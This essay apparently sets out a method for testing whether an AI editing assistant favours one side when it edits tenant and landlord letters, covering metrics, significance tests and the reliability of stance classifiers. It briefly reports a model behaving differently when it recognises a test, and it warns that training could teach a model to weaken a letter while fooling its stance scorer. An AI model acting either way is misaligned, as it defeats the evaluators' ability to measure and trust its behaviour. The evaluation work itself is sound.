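The assistant should receive the two letters in separate conversations, and both should look like ordinary requests, because models increasingly recognise tests. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how the model's behaviour changed. An assistant that noticed it was handling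 one of two matching letters might take more care than it does with real letters. The company should also keep some disputes out of its training data, so that the test shows whether the policy carries over to new ones.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share of terms kept | Marked terms still in the text, divided by all the marked terms that the request didn't cover |
| Directional bias | The average drift of the two texts in a pair |
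| Compression | Half the fall in the distance between their stance scores |
| Edits outside scope | Changes that the request didn't cover, per 100 words |
| Flag precision | Useful flags divided by all flags |
| Flag recall | Problems the assistant flagged, divided by all the problems worth flagging |
| Gap between sides | Any measure for one side's texts minus the same measure for the other side's |

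The second and third measures come from the drift in each letter. If *β*ₜ is the drift in the tenant's letter, which has the higher score to begin with, and *β*ₗ is the drift in the landlord's, then:

directional bias = (*β*ₜ + *β*ₗ) / 2

compression = (*β*ₗ − *β*ₜ) / 2

Suppose the tenant's letter falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and the landlord's rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The drifts are −0.08 and 0.04, so the directional bias is −0.02, a slight push towards the landlord's side. The compression is 0.06. Negative compression would mean that the edits had made both letters more extreme, which Röttger and colleagues' findings suggest could happen.

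Averages over many pairs can hide errors that cancel out. An assistant that favoured tenants in half the pairs and landlords in the other half would show no directional bias. The results should therefore include the average size of the drift, ignoring its direction.

Two proofreaders could independently mark each edit as within or outside the scope of the user's request. They should list changes of meaning separately, because adding "may" to an accusation matters more than moving five commas.

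Flagging should be tested for both precision and recall because an assistant can easily score well on either one alone. Suppose a set of letters contains 40 problems worth flagging, and the assistant raises 60 flags, 30 of which each identify a different problem. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 30/60, or 50%. Its recall, the share of problems it catches, is 30/40, or 75%. Flagging every sentence would raise recall to 100% but annoy users with needless flags, while flagging only the most obvious accusation could give perfect precision but miss 39 problems.

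A small gap between sides isn't enough for a good result, because an assistant that deleted every insult from both letters would have no gap but would have deferred to neither writer.

### One invented result

Suppose a company asks the assistant to correct only the grammar in 200 pairs of letters, and counts one insult per letter. The assistant keeps the insult in 92% of the tenants' letters and 80% of the landlords', a gap of 12 percentage points.

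The standard error shows how much a gap like this would typically vary by chance if the company repeated the test with new letters. Treating the two groups as unrelated, it is:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.034

The standard error is 3.4 points, so the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The true gap probably lies between about 5 and 19 points.

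Counting all five marked words in each letter would give 1,000 words a side, but these wouldn't be independent pieces of evidence, because an assistant making a letter more polite may change three of that letter's marked words at once. The company should calculate one result for each letter and compare those results.

A paired test is better still, because the calculation above ignores the way each tenant's letter matches a landlord's. Some pairs are about bitter disputes and tempt the assistant to soften both letters, while others are mild and tempt it to soften neither. Comparing letters within pairs removes this variation. The 200 pairs might divide like this:

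| | Landlord's insult kept | Landlord's insult removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's insult kept | 154 | 30 |
| Tenant's insult removed | 6 | 10 |

In 164 pairs the assistant treated both letters alike, so they say nothing about which side it favours. The evidence is in the other 36. If the assistant favoured neither side, those would split roughly 18 to 18, but they split 30 to 6. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, gives:

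(30 − 6) / √(30 + 6) = 24/6 = 4

With the same letters, the paired test raises the evidence of a difference from 3.5 standard errors to 4. This advantage grows as the letters in each pair become more alike, and nearly disappears if the pairs are badly matched. The paired test also gives the company a list of 36 pairs to read.

A gap of this size would show that the assistant treats the letters differently, but not why. Perhaps "deadbeat" is harsher than "slumlord". The company could try other insults for each side, or give the same letters to human proofreaders. If the proofreaders also removed more of the landlords' insults, the pairs would need revising before anyone accused the assistant of bias.

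A company that found no significant gap shouldn't conclude that none exists, because a test with 200 pairs like these could easily miss a real gap of 4 or 5 points. Halving the standard error would take about 800 pairs.

### Whether a classifier can measure the drift

It is easy to check whether "slumlord" is still in a letter, but measuring directional bias and compression requires stance scores, which usually come from a classifier. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media* (He, Tang and Chen, 2026) shows how easily wording can mislead these classifiers. Its program, ContentFuzz, rewrites a post until a stance classifier changes its label. The program was meant to help writers reach people who disagree with them, on the theory that platforms use stance labels to decide who sees a post.

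In each round, a language model writes five new versions of the post, with instructions to keep its meaning, stance and tone. If one of them changes the classifier's label, the program stops. Otherwise it saves the versions that made the classifier less confident and starts the next round from the one the classifier was least confident about.

ContentFuzz changed the label on 41% to 91% of the posts that a classifier had first labelled correctly, depending on the classifier and the collection of posts. In one test, half of the successful attempts took no more than two rounds. An automatic check found that the new version contradicted the original about 1% of the time. For example, one writer doubted that 3D printing would replace ordinary manufacturing, because printing is slow and works with few materials. The new version made the same argument, but the label changed from "against" to "favor".

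These figures overstate the risk for ordinary edits, because the program searched for wording that would fool the classifier. The classifiers were also weak even on the original posts, with accuracy ranging from 41% to 78%, whereas those in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study of edited posts averaged about 87% accuracy.

Some rewrites also changed more than the researchers acknowledge. One anti-abortion post became a complaint about "a disturbing increase in the loss of young lives", with no mention of abortion, and the classifier's new label of "neutral" seems fair. In the tweet collection, the automatic check found that only 67% of the rewrites implied everything in the original. He and colleagues, along with two outside researchers, reviewed the published examples and agreed that the rewrites kept the core meaning. But they had seen the originals, which made it easy to fill in what the rewrites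 left out.

The results are more worrying for training than for testing, because reinforcement learning is also a search for text that a classifier scores well. ContentFuzz found texts with the same meaning but different labels. A model trained to avoid stance drift might instead find edits that weaken a tenant's complaint without changing its score.

A large language model may be a better judge of stance, but its output can also depend on the form of a sentence. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four small open-weight models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7, then reworded the statements without changing the policy. For example, "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate" became "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be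 able to request".

Rewording that kept the meaning shifted the smallest Gemma model's answers by between 0.6 and 1.2 points on average, depending on the kind of rewording. The larger models' answers shifted less. Replacing a verb with a phrase, such as "request" with "make a request for", had the least effect. The models also had trouble with real changes of meaning, and sometimes their answers to a statement and its negation fell on the same side of the scale.

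Huang and colleagues measured the models' own agreement, not their ability to judge what a letter's author thinks. A model could give inconsistent opinions of its own and still judge other people's accurately. But the study gives a company good reason to check its judge. The company could reword some test letters without changing their meaning, reverse the meaning of others, and see whether the judge's scores change only when the meaning does.

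### Letting authors judge their own texts

The people who wrote the letters are the best judges of whether an edit still says what they meant. Real tenants and landlords should record their opinions before seeing any edit, as in any good study of stance drift. They should then compare the assistant's version with a human proofreader's without knowing which is which. They could also list the words they would mind losing and say whether they would sign each version.

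Writers, like the reviewers of ContentFuzz's examples, know what the original said, so they may not notice that the new version leaves some of it out. A second group of readers should therefore see only one version of each letter and say what the writer wants and how strongly. If the tenant says that the edited letter still accuses the landlord of theft, but most readers see only a dispute about a late payment, the edit has failed.

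A full test with 200 pairs would need 400 authors and many more readers, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every small update to a model. A company could use automatic scores for routine checks and run the full test only for major releases. Each full test would show how often the automatic scores agree with the authors. If the scores agreed with landlords less often than with tenants, the company would have to fix them before trusting any comparison between the two sides.
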